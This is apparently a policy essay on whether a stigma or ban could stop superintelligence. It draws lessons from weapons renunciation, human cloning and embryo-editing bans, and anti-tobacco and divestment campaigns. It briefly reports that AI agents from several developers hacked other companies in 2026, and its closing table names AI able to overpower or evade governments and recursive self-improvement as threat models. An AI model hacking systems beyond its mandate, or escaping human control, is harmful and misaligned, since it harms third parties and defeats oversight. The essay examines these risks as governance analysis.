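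Sandberg is nevertheless pessimistic about bans. He thinks they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology can be developed cheaply out of sight, the incentives are strong, or many parties are involved. In the 1990s the American government failed to limit the spread of strong encryption, largely because code is so easy to copy. No ban in his survey was fully effective. But he notes that researchers and businesses are easier to deter than criminals, because they usually work openly and depend on the rest of society for money and prestige. A stigma is also most likely to affect people who value their standing.

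On Sandberg's criteria, superintelligence falls somewhere in between. For now, training the most capable AI systems takes enormous data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. But many companies want to build superintelligence, and no single authority governs them all.

### Which causes could recur for superintelligence?

The most promising cause is the belief, shared by Erlander and Nixon, that the weapon would endanger its owner. A government that thought it could not control a superintelligence would have little reason to want one, and an adviser could make that case without appealing to shame. That argument would not persuade officials who thought their own engineers could keep control.

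Delay could also help with superintelligence. Erlander only had to persuade the bomb's supporters to wait while public opinion changed. But he had more than ten years, and Swedish scientists were not earning money from each step towards a weapon. Maas thinks past restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain and brought no profit along the way, and where a single institution controlled the work. He finds these features weak or absent in AI.

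Rivals might copy Argentina and Brazil by inspecting each other's facilities before they fully trust each other. Suppliers might use AI companies' dependence on advanced chips as leverage, as the United States did with Sweden's need for nuclear fuel. Campaigners can also learn from South Africa, where pressure failed while the government expected to be punished whatever it did. If critics condemn an AI company as strongly for selling ordinary software as for building superintelligence, its managers may conclude, as Buys did, that stopping would gain them nothing. They need to believe that stopping would restore their reputation.

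Other causes are unlikely to recur. Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on when he gave up biological ones, but superintelligence may have no such substitute. Sweden could rely on a stronger country for protection, which the strongest countries cannot do. South Africa's government destroyed its bombs to keep them from its successors, and few governments are likely to do the same with an AI system.

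A renunciation also binds only the state that makes it. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons was a success for Sweden whatever other countries did, and the world has so far survived the ten states that did build them. A taboo in the strong sense would have to stop every state and company able to build an uncontrollable system, including those that had already invested the most.

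## What do human cloning and heritable gene editing show?

Unlike one state's decision to give up a weapon, the prohibition on cloning people has had to hold in every country with a good fertility laboratory. As far as anyone knows, it has, and nobody has shown that they have produced a cloned child in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born. Editing the genes of embryos that will become babies carried a similar stigma until 2018, when a Chinese scientist did it in secret. He went to prison, but companies now openly raise money to develop the technique.

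Unlike mirror bacteria, human cloning and heritable gene editing offer something that particular people want, such as a child of their own without a family disease. They are therefore a harder test of whether a stigma against building a technology can last.

### What the two techniques are

A clone is a genetic copy. To make one, scientists replace an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. In reproductive cloning they place the resulting embryo in a womb, while in research cloning they grow it for only a few days and then take stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue.

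*To Do or Not To Do* (Nichols, 2025) defines heritable editing as changing the DNA of a fertilized egg or embryo so that later generations can inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors already use somatic editing, which changes a patient's non-reproductive cells and does not affect the patient's children. American regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023.

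### Dolly and the bans on cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned an adult ewe. The clone, Dolly, was the only lamb born from 277 eggs given new nuclei. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily. Ian Wilmut, who had led the work, also opposed cloning humans.

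Many people's first reaction was disgust. In an essay that year, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that the feeling deserved respect even from people who could not explain it. Clinton's bioethics advisers judged any attempt to clone a child morally unacceptable for the time being on the narrower ground that it was unsafe, and left the deeper objections for further debate.

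Governments moved quickly against human reproductive cloning. UNESCO's members declared in November 1997 that it was contrary to human dignity, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature two months later. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted twice to ban both reproductive and research cloning, but the Senate did not agree.

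The same dispute prevented a global treaty against reproductive cloning, even though every government said it opposed the practice. France and Germany proposed a UN convention in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others blocked agreement by insisting that it ban research cloning too. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the subject. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Belgium, Britain and China opposed cloning babies but voted against the declaration because they allowed research cloning.

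The stigma against human cloning survived without the treaty. In December 2002 a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed the birth of a cloned girl. It never produced any evidence, and scientists treated the claim with contempt. *From Slaves to Synths?* lists human cloning, along with biological and chemical weapons, among the few red lines that already exist. Lack of skill explains less of this restraint than it once did. Researchers in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, a Shanghai team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, and pet owners can pay to have a dog cloned. But cloning still fails so often that an attempt on a person would probably involve many miscarriages.

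### The 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory, was born in England in 1978. IVF also gave scientists spare embryos to study. A US government ethics board suggested in 1979 that research on them should stop 14 days after fertilization. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990 and created a licensing authority to enforce it.

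At about 14 days the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people saw it as the point at which an individual begins. Three members of Warnock's committee were not persuaded and opposed all embryo research. Warnock thought the law needed a precise limit more than a perfect one. An inspector could check a laboratory's records against a 14-day limit without having to decide when life begins.

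Scientists also gained from the 14-day limit, because the law now protected research that stayed within it. In 1985 the House of Commons had voted 238 to 66 for a bill to end embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time.

For about three decades the 14-day rule also didn't restrict scientists' work, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Then in 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Many scientists want to study the days that follow, when some birth defects and miscarriages begin. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden work to case-by-case review. In late 2024 Britain's licensing authority recommended a 28-day limit, which only Parliament could enact. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs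 may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that the usual limit is still 14 days in most countries that allow the research.

People who disagreed about embryos could accept the simple 14-day limit on research, but pressure to extend it began as soon as scientists could reach it. Some British politicians want to copy the approach for AI. In a House of Lords debate on a superintelligence moratorium in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited Warnock's limit as the model to follow. Clement-Jones (2026) replied in *Superintelligent AI* that a Lords committee had recommended this approach eight years earlier, without success. Warnock's limit had thirty quiet years to become customary. A limit on AI would probably have far fewer, because companies are already working as close to the frontier as they can.

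### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells. The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine project. Investigators later found that he had forged the ethics approval, and that other people had taken blood tests in place of the HIV-positive men, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment.

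Twin girls, Lulu and Nana, were born in autumn 2018. News of them leaked in late November, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. At the summit, He Jiankui claimed to have made them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The data he showed were weak evidence for this. The edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and one twin still had an intact copy of the gene. The girls also didn't need the protection, because doctors can wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on the virus.

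He told the summit that he was proud of the experiment, but more than 120 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling it crazy, and the summit's organizers called it irresponsible. The science ministry ordered him to stop. His university said it had known nothing about the work, which he had done while on unpaid leave, and it dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two colleagues who had helped him. A third edited child had been born by then.

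By most markers, the taboo against heritable gene editing was strong. He Jiankui hid his work, his profession condemned him, and people with no legal duty to punish him did so. But he had told several American scientists what he was planning. Some tried to talk him out of it, and none raised the alarm in public.

Afterwards the field mostly kept the position it had held since 2015, that editing babies was wrong until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. The organizers in Hong Kong even said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called instead for a moratorium. The Chinese government went furthest, and from March 2021 anyone who implanted an edited or cloned human embryo could face up to seven years in prison. It had earlier convicted He under a law about medical licences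 because its guidelines on embryos carried no criminal penalty.

### Moratorium calls and start-ups

Heritable editing for reproduction is now illegal in 70 countries, by Hunt's count. The United States prohibits it less directly than most. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve clinical trials, from considering any application that involves edited embryos. Congress has to renew this measure each year.

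In May 2025 three organizations that represent scientists and companies in gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. ISCT (2025) cites the lack of evidence of safety, the small number of cases in which editing would help, the lack of ethical agreement, and fear of a market in enhancement. Besides legal bans, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) proposes denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who do unsanctioned work, and restricting their access to equipment and materials. BioNews points out that the call has no legal force.

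Investors, however, were funding embryo-editing research. In autumn 2025, Lucas Harrington, who earned his doctorate in the lab of CRISPR co-inventor Jennifer Doudna, announced that his company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. A report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, called this the largest known investment in the "taboo technology". The backers include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025).

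The three gene-therapy bodies responded that November by calling for members of their own field to be stigmatized. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established legal and ethical frameworks.

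Start-ups continued to pursue embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur, closed her first embryo-editing company in March 2026 after what she called co-founder conflict. Her new company, Origin Genomics, promised in its launch statement to do only research, only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. But in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie said she hoped the data would persuade Congress to lift the FDA's ban, and that if the technique proved safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it.

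Governments have loosened their rules only in limited ways. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing that some scholars read as permission, though lawyers disagreed about whether an older health law still forbade it. Britain and Australia allow mitochondrial replacement, which gives a child a small amount of a donor's DNA to prevent disease, and a daughter can pass that DNA on to her children. The least certain case is the United Arab Emirates, where Preventive has looked into working. Katherine Long of the *Wall Street Journal* said on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that embryo editing is legal there. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* says only that the rules may be more flexible. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism".

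### Why the stigma held for so long

Disgust is the explanation closest to the word "taboo", and it probably mattered most in the first weeks after Dolly. But it does not seem to last by itself. Many people found IVF repugnant in the 1970s and stopped once healthy babies were born and infertile couples wanted the treatment. Disgust at embryo editing may be fading too. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* mentions a July 2026 European survey in which more people supported embryo editing than opposed it.

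Weak demand explains more of the restraint than taboo does. Hardly anyone needs a clone, since infertile couples have other ways to have children. Heritable editing has few customers because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, said on KQED that when both parents carry one copy of a harmful recessive gene, on average only one embryo in four will have the disease. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, says editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people.

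But those few can want it badly. Nicole Ezra, whose family carries a mutation that leads to bowel cancer, had most of her large intestine removed at 13. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one unaffected embryo, and she miscarried. They have invested in Origin and given it three of their affected embryos. Enhancement would be the larger market. Harrington and Tie both say they are interested only in disease, but Long reported that Armstrong had talked privately about using such techniques to improve human traits, for example by increasing bone density. Other companies already offer to test embryos for height and IQ.

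The field is also small. Making an edited baby takes embryologists, donated eggs and a cooperative clinic, and most of the people involved know one another and depend on the same journals. These ties make shaming effective, but they did not lead He Jiankui's American confidants to speak out.

Governments enforced the disapproval by controlling licences and funding. A British laboratory that keeps an embryo too long breaks the law and could lose its licence. He Jiankui went to prison for practising medicine without a licence. Funding gives governments less control, at least in the United States, where Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys embryos. The government therefore has few grants to withdraw from embryo editing, and private investors fund it instead.

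Human cloning and heritable gene editing involve much the same experts, clinics and regulators, but the stigma against cloning has held up better. The most likely reason is lower demand for cloning, though many people also find cloning more disgusting, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

### Does money weaken the stigma?

The timing suggests that money weakens the taboo. Before 2025, scientists who wanted edited babies mostly spoke about a distant future, and now a company can announce the plan and recruit staff. In June 2025, according to Undark, about 100 people, including investors and scientists, met in Berkeley to discuss engineering smarter and stronger children. But the science also improved during those years. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a biologist at UCLA, told Hunt that six years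 ago she had thought editing human embryos was "a non-starter", and that new studies of base editing had changed her mind about its future as a therapy. Because scientists had condemned editing mainly as unsafe, their opposition was bound to weaken as it became safer, with or without investors.

The investors have so far made it respectable in some circles to propose editing babies. Neither Preventive nor Origin claims to be ready to start a pregnancy, and both promise to prove first that editing is safe. Both companies still defend themselves to critics and deny that they are pursuing enhancement, which suggests that some of the norm survives.

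Commercial interests also helped to defend the stigma. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose more than 400 members include companies that develop somatic treatments, called for a moratorium, warning that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. Those companies could lose patients and public trust if edited babies caused a scandal.

### Which explanations carry over to AI

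Weak demand seems to have done the most to hold back human cloning and heritable gene editing, but it does not hold back superintelligence, because AI companies can sell each step towards it. Disgust may help a little, since some people recoil from machines that imitate humans. But a more capable model looks much like the one before it, and people have no equivalent of a cloned baby to picture.

Few organizations can train the most capable AI systems, so the top of that field is small too. But its leading companies have their own money and don't depend on grants or journals for their standing. The behaviour of He's confidants also shows that insiders who disapprove may still say nothing, which matters for any plan that relies on researchers to refuse or report such work.

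Doctors need a licence to put an embryo in a womb, but in most countries engineers need no permission to train a model. Governments could choose to require a licence for that too. Industry support for the stigma would be harder to reproduce. Gene-therapy companies could condemn embryo editing because most of them sold something else. Several of the largest AI companies are pursuing superintelligence themselves, often with the same staff who work on their ordinary AI products, so they would be condemning their own plans.

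## Can a profitable and useful product be stigmatized?

Cigarettes and fossil fuels are a closer guide than weapons or human cloning to what stigma could do to AI companies, which already sell popular products and use the money to build more capable systems. Unlike weapons and human cloning, which have few paying customers, cigarettes and fossil fuels have had billions, and both industries were rich and well connected when campaigners set out to stigmatize them.

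### How smoking lost its respectability

Denormalization is a campaign to make a common product or industry socially unacceptable. According to *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015*, it works by changing people's beliefs about how common a behaviour is and whether others approve of it. Much of the denormalization of smoking was under way before the process had a name. According to *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, tobacco campaigners took up the idea in the late 1990s and wanted to discredit the industry's tactics as well as the habit.

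In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. This gave smokers a reason to stop but other people little reason to object, because smokers could say they were harming only themselves. Evidence that smoking harmed bystanders later refuted this. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer more often than those married to non-smokers. Five years later the Surgeon General concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes disease. A polling firm working for the tobacco industry's trade association had already warned in 1978 that concern about passive smoking was the most dangerous development yet for the industry's survival.

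Governments banned smoking in shared spaces because it harmed bystanders. The United States ended smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990. California banned it in most indoor workplaces from 1995, and in 2004 Ireland became the first country to do so nationwide, including in pubs. These bans changed both of the beliefs that denormalization works on. People indoors saw fewer smokers, and smokers who had to go outside could tell that others minded. Advertising bans also helped by removing the industry's portrayal of smoking as glamorous. A ban on cigarette advertisements on American television and radio took effect in January 1971.

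*A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement* describes how California's tobacco control programme set out to make tobacco "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible". The programme's staff expected people to smoke less as their communities came to disapprove, so they focused more on local rules and etiquette than on individual smokers.

The industry's own papers then shifted much of the blame from smokers to manufacturers. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A month later an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, to Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".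 Mississippi sued the industry that year, and most other states followed. Their lawsuits made millions more pages public, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

The last step was to keep tobacco companies away from their regulators. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in February 2005 as the first binding international treaty on public health. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet the companies only when they must, do so openly, and refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. Governments should also denormalize the industry's charitable work, because a company can buy respect with donations. Governments have applied the treaty unevenly. *Concern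 about passive smoking and tobacco control policies in European countries* found large differences among the treaty's members more than five years after it took effect. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

### How much did disapproval reduce smoking?

In the mid-1960s, 42 per cent of American adults smoked. By 1990 about a quarter did, and in 2024 the rate was 9.9 per cent, according to a national survey of 32,629 adults (CIDRAP, *Tobacco use among US adults, 2023-2024*). Preliminary data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put it at 9 per cent in 2025, while about 7 per cent of adults used electronic cigarettes (AJC, *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low*, 2026). The decline has been slower elsewhere, and the World Health Organization estimated that 1.2 billion people still used tobacco in 2024.

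Much of the fall in American smoking came before the leaked documents and most of the indoor bans, so deliberate denormalization can't explain all of it. Price explains a good deal of it. An analysis in the magazine Choices (2004) found that a 10 per cent rise in price cut consumption by 2.6 per cent in the years 1971 to 1981, and by 5.8 per cent in the 1980s.

In *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, Glantz and Benjamin Alamar tried to measure disapproval in the same way, building an index from people's answers about where smoking should be allowed and comparing it with cigarette consumption. A given percentage change in the index was associated with about the same change in consumption as an equal percentage change in price, and the two effects were independent. The result is suggestive, but places with few smokers are also likely to want more smoking bans,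 so low consumption may partly cause the disapproval. Glantz was also a leading campaigner against the tobacco industry.

Other studies also find that disapproval matters, but they don't settle how much. Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti-smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, estimated how much Americans would have smoked without the campaign. Major events such as the Surgeon General's report temporarily cut annual consumption per person by 4 to 5 per cent, but lasting change took persistent publicity. Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, followed 1,348 Australian smokers and linked signs of disapproval, such as embarrassment at being a smoker, to thinking about quitting and taking steps towards it. They re-interviewed the smokers after only a week, too soon to know who stopped for good.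 France raised prices, introduced plain packs and ran publicity campaigns at almost the same time, and *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France* acknowledges that the effects are hard to separate.

Higher prices and public disapproval probably reinforced each other in reducing smoking. Voters who dislike smoke are more willing to tax cigarettes, and a smaller price rise may be enough to make an embarrassed smoker quit. Disapproval also hurt people it was not aimed at. Research on smokers found that it stigmatized those who had tried and failed to quit, as well as people who already carried a stigma for another condition. A campaign against AI could similarly go wrong if it shamed office workers for using chatbots but ignored the companies training the next models.

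Meanwhile, the manufacturers raised prices, sold more in poorer countries and moved into electronic cigarettes. By 2013 the big tobacco companies were worth about $500 billion, and their value had grown by nearly 15 per cent a year since 1995. Forty years of denormalization had made smoking unfashionable in rich countries but had not stopped anyone from making cigarettes. This is closer to the weak form of taboo than to the strong one.

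### Divestment and the stigma on fossil fuels

Divestment means selling or refusing to buy a company's shares or debt because the investor thinks its business is wrong, rather than unprofitable. In 2012 the climate group 350.org asked institutions to stop new investment in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell their existing holdings within five years. The group had in mind the 1980s campaigns against companies doing business in South Africa.

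*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) rejects the idea that divestment works by depriving a company of money. University endowments and public pension funds held about $12 trillion, of which 2 to 5 per cent, or $240 billion to $600 billion, was in oil and gas shares. If they had sold all of those shares, investors with no moral objection would soon have bought them. Past campaigns had led to far smaller sales. In three decades, only about 80 of some 1,000 likely funds and organisations had substantially divested from tobacco, and they had sold about $5 billion.

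Ansar and his co-authors expected divestment to do most of its damage through stigma. A share's value depends on how much cash investors expect from it, how likely they think the cash is to arrive, and the return they require. If a hypothetical company pays $10 a year per share and investors require a 10 per cent return, each share is worth $100. If divestment pushed the required return up to 10.1 per cent, the price would fall to about $99. But if investors came to believe there was a one in five chance that a new law would shut the company down, the price would fall to about $80, even for investors who cared nothing about the climate. In almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, campaigners had won restrictive laws, although public anger may have produced both the campaigns and the laws. Stigma can also deter suppliers, customers and recruits.

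They did not expect the stigma to destroy the industry, because companies dilute it by diversifying and a few become scapegoats while the others escape. They thought coal companies were the most exposed, because they were smaller and their shares were harder to sell. They advised campaigners to concentrate on bank loans, which come from fewer sources than share capital. A review for the University of Cambridge describes a continuing argument between people who think stigma weakens the companies' political power and critics who call divestment a hollow gesture.

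Later measurements mostly support the prediction. By 2023 campaigners had counted about 1,600 institutions, with total assets of around $40 trillion, that had promised at least some divestment. Only a small part of that money had ever been in fossil fuels. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that divestment at its current scale changes a company's cost of capital too little to affect its decisions. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found a clearer effect where banks had stopped lending to coal. Companies that depended on those banks borrowed less and were more likely to close power plants. Even so, the world burned a record amount of coal in 2024.

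Many of the promises did not last. In 2020 the oil company BP pledged to cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030. It reduced the target in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, when it announced more spending on oil and gas. In December 2024 and January 2025 the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which aimed to align lending with climate goals. The alliance closed in October 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar group for fund managers in January 2025 and said that membership had brought legal inquiries from public officials.

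Those inquiries came from politicians who stigmatized avoiding fossil fuels instead of investing in them. Texas passed a law in 2021 to penalize financial firms that boycott energy companies, and in 2024 it joined ten other states in suing BlackRock and two rivals over their influence on coal producers. In Houston, avoiding oil had become as risky for a fund's reputation as owning it was on some university campuses. Fossil fuels had more defenders outside the industry than tobacco ever did, probably because far more people depended on them for work and heating.

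### What AI companies are worth

AI's commercial position is already stronger than the one tobacco companies had to defend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report. NPR discloses that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters. The report values the company at about $1.5 trillion. Some other reports put it at over $2 trillion, which matches the opening price, about a third above the offer price.

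Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the second. The company spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year and about $5 billion more in the third quarter. Most of the revenue seems to come from businesses.

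Larger companies are spending far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for data centres, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an account of its campaigns, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complains that the leading builders of data centres have not disclosed what their AI products earn. The public has adopted these products quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

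Ordinary savers often share in the AI industry's success without having chosen to. UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*, relaying an analysis reported by Fortune, puts American state and local pension funds' holdings of AI-linked shares at $578 billion to $707 billion in June 2026, or 9 to 11 per cent of their assets. If a stigma brought those shares down, the pension funds of teachers and police officers would lose part of their assets.

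### Who has shunned the developers?

Campaigners count the institutions that renounce fossil fuels, but nobody seems to have counted those that refuse to deal with frontier AI developers. Several investors objected publicly in the autumn of 2026, but most wanted the companies to behave differently and did not reject the product.

Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had better control of the risks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that the funds had only about $7 million of exposure to the company. They would own more once it listed, because they track a share index that would include it. The company went ahead with the listing in November. Campaigners against oil wanted funds to sell their shares, but an index fund buys shares in any large company,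 even one its trustees have criticized.

Ben Caldecott, who co-wrote the 2013 study of divestment, writes in *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) that few investors have worked out what they believe about AI, although seven companies linked to it make up about a fifth of the MSCI World, a widely used share index. In October 2026 investors with more than $11 trillion in assets jointly asked companies for published AI policies and board oversight, but their statement took no position on the questions that divide investors. Aylward (2026), in *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?*, notes that some people do want to keep AI out of their portfolios.

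Some ethical investors have instead bought shares in an AI developer. Ellmen (2026), in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors*, reports that three American philanthropic funds, the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, together paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares in 2024. They thought the company's mission matched their own, and the shares have reportedly risen fiftyfold since. A developer with a reputation for caution can therefore attract the investors who would otherwise be most likely to shun the industry.

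Insurers have shown some reluctance to cover AI, but because they fear unpredictable losses, not because they think it immoral. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some corporate policies. Universities have mostly been customers. California State University bought ChatGPT in 2025 for more than 460,000 students. The best-known customer to turn against a frontier developer was the US Department of Defense, which labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 because the company would not let it use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its models, whereas a taboo would need customers to punish developers for building dangerous AI.

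### How AI differs from cigarettes and coal

The benefits of AI spread through the economy, whereas cigarettes benefited smokers, tobacco farmers and the treasury. In this respect AI resembles fossil fuels. The stigma against fossil fuels fell on producers, while nearly everyone, including the campaigners, kept using the fuels. It was strongest against coal, which was the easiest to replace.

Harm from superintelligence is harder to show than harm from tobacco. Hirayama could count deaths among women who had never smoked, but nobody has died because people lost control of a superintelligence. The closest thing to visible harm came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several developers turned out to have hacked other companies. California and other states have since sued OpenAI. Lawsuits did great damage to tobacco because they exposed what companies had privately known, and these could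 produce embarrassing documents too. But AI developers already admit much of the danger in public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* notes that Anthropic has said AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that risk factors fill about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of its prospectus. A company can't easily be accused of hiding a danger that it describes to its shareholders. Critics would have to argue that seeing the danger and continuing is worse, which is a harder case to make to a jury.

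The fund in that article's title would receive 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares to give away for the public good. Under the tobacco guidelines, governments would treat such a fund as an attempt to buy respect. Governments could not easily apply the rest of Article 5.3 to AI, because officials depend on developers to explain what their systems can do.

AI companies may nevertheless be more exposed than tobacco companies to a loss of investor confidence. A cigarette maker's value rests on existing sales, and it needs little outside money. Anthropic's shares sold for roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were paying mostly for growth they expected from more capable systems. If stigma made a ban on such systems seem likely, even investors with no moral objection could lose a lot of money. Technology shares fell after the American elections of November 2026, when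 investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. AI developers also need outside money for computing, so investors could slow them by refusing to supply it, whereas selling tobacco shares never slowed Philip Morris. For now, demand for shares is strong. Anthropic increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million and still sold them above its intended price range.

Smokers could switch to nicotine gum or electronic cigarettes, and power companies could replace coal with gas or solar power. But nothing else promises what superintelligence does, such as faster and better research than any human could do. The closest substitute is the AI that companies already sell, and they could give up superintelligence while keeping their present business if someone could define the boundary between the two.

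## What exactly would be forbidden?

People disagree about where to draw the line between superintelligence and the AI that companies already sell. Drafters of laws, treaties and petitions have tried several kinds of line. The strictest would forbid companies from training models that anyone can download today, while the loosest would permit anything short of a machine able to overthrow a government.

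### Why a stigma needs a line

People can shame someone for an act only if they can tell that he has done it. The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons met this condition because any first use was a breach. A taboo on building superintelligence has to meet a harder standard, because people would need to recognize the breach before the system was finished. It should also permit most ordinary work, since people rarely despise what their colleagues do every day.

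A clear line can still fail to hold. In March 2023 an open letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), asked all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The line was fairly clear because GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The leading labs did not pause. Within two years companies were giving away models that outperformed GPT-4, and training one now carries no stigma.

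The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its preamble describes as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It names no particular model, and it sets conditions for lifting the ban but no test for which systems the ban covers. The lack of a test probably made the statement easier to sign, since people who would have disagreed about the test did not have to choose one.

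A name can help mark what is forbidden if people use it consistently. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September 2026 President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. If that usage spreads, the word will cover ordinary AI such as spam filters, and campaigners will need another word for what they want to ban.

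### Five candidate lines

| Line | What triggers it | Who could observe a breach | Useful work it would also catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level or greater ability | A system equals or surpasses people across many domains | Developers and outside testers, mostly after training | General assistants for science, medicine and office work | People dispute which tasks count and which humans to compare |
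| Capacity to overpower governments | A system could disable or evade the authorities | Testers running simulations; the public only after a disaster | Some military and security tools | Nobody can safely confirm it, so developers can deny it |
| Training compute | A training run exceeds a set number of operations | The company, its cloud provider and chip inspectors | Large but harmless models | Better methods get more ability from the same number |
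| Recursive self-improvement | AI directs the development of new AI | Company staff and whistleblowers | Automated software tuning and chip design | It happens by degrees, and a person can approve steps without understanding them |
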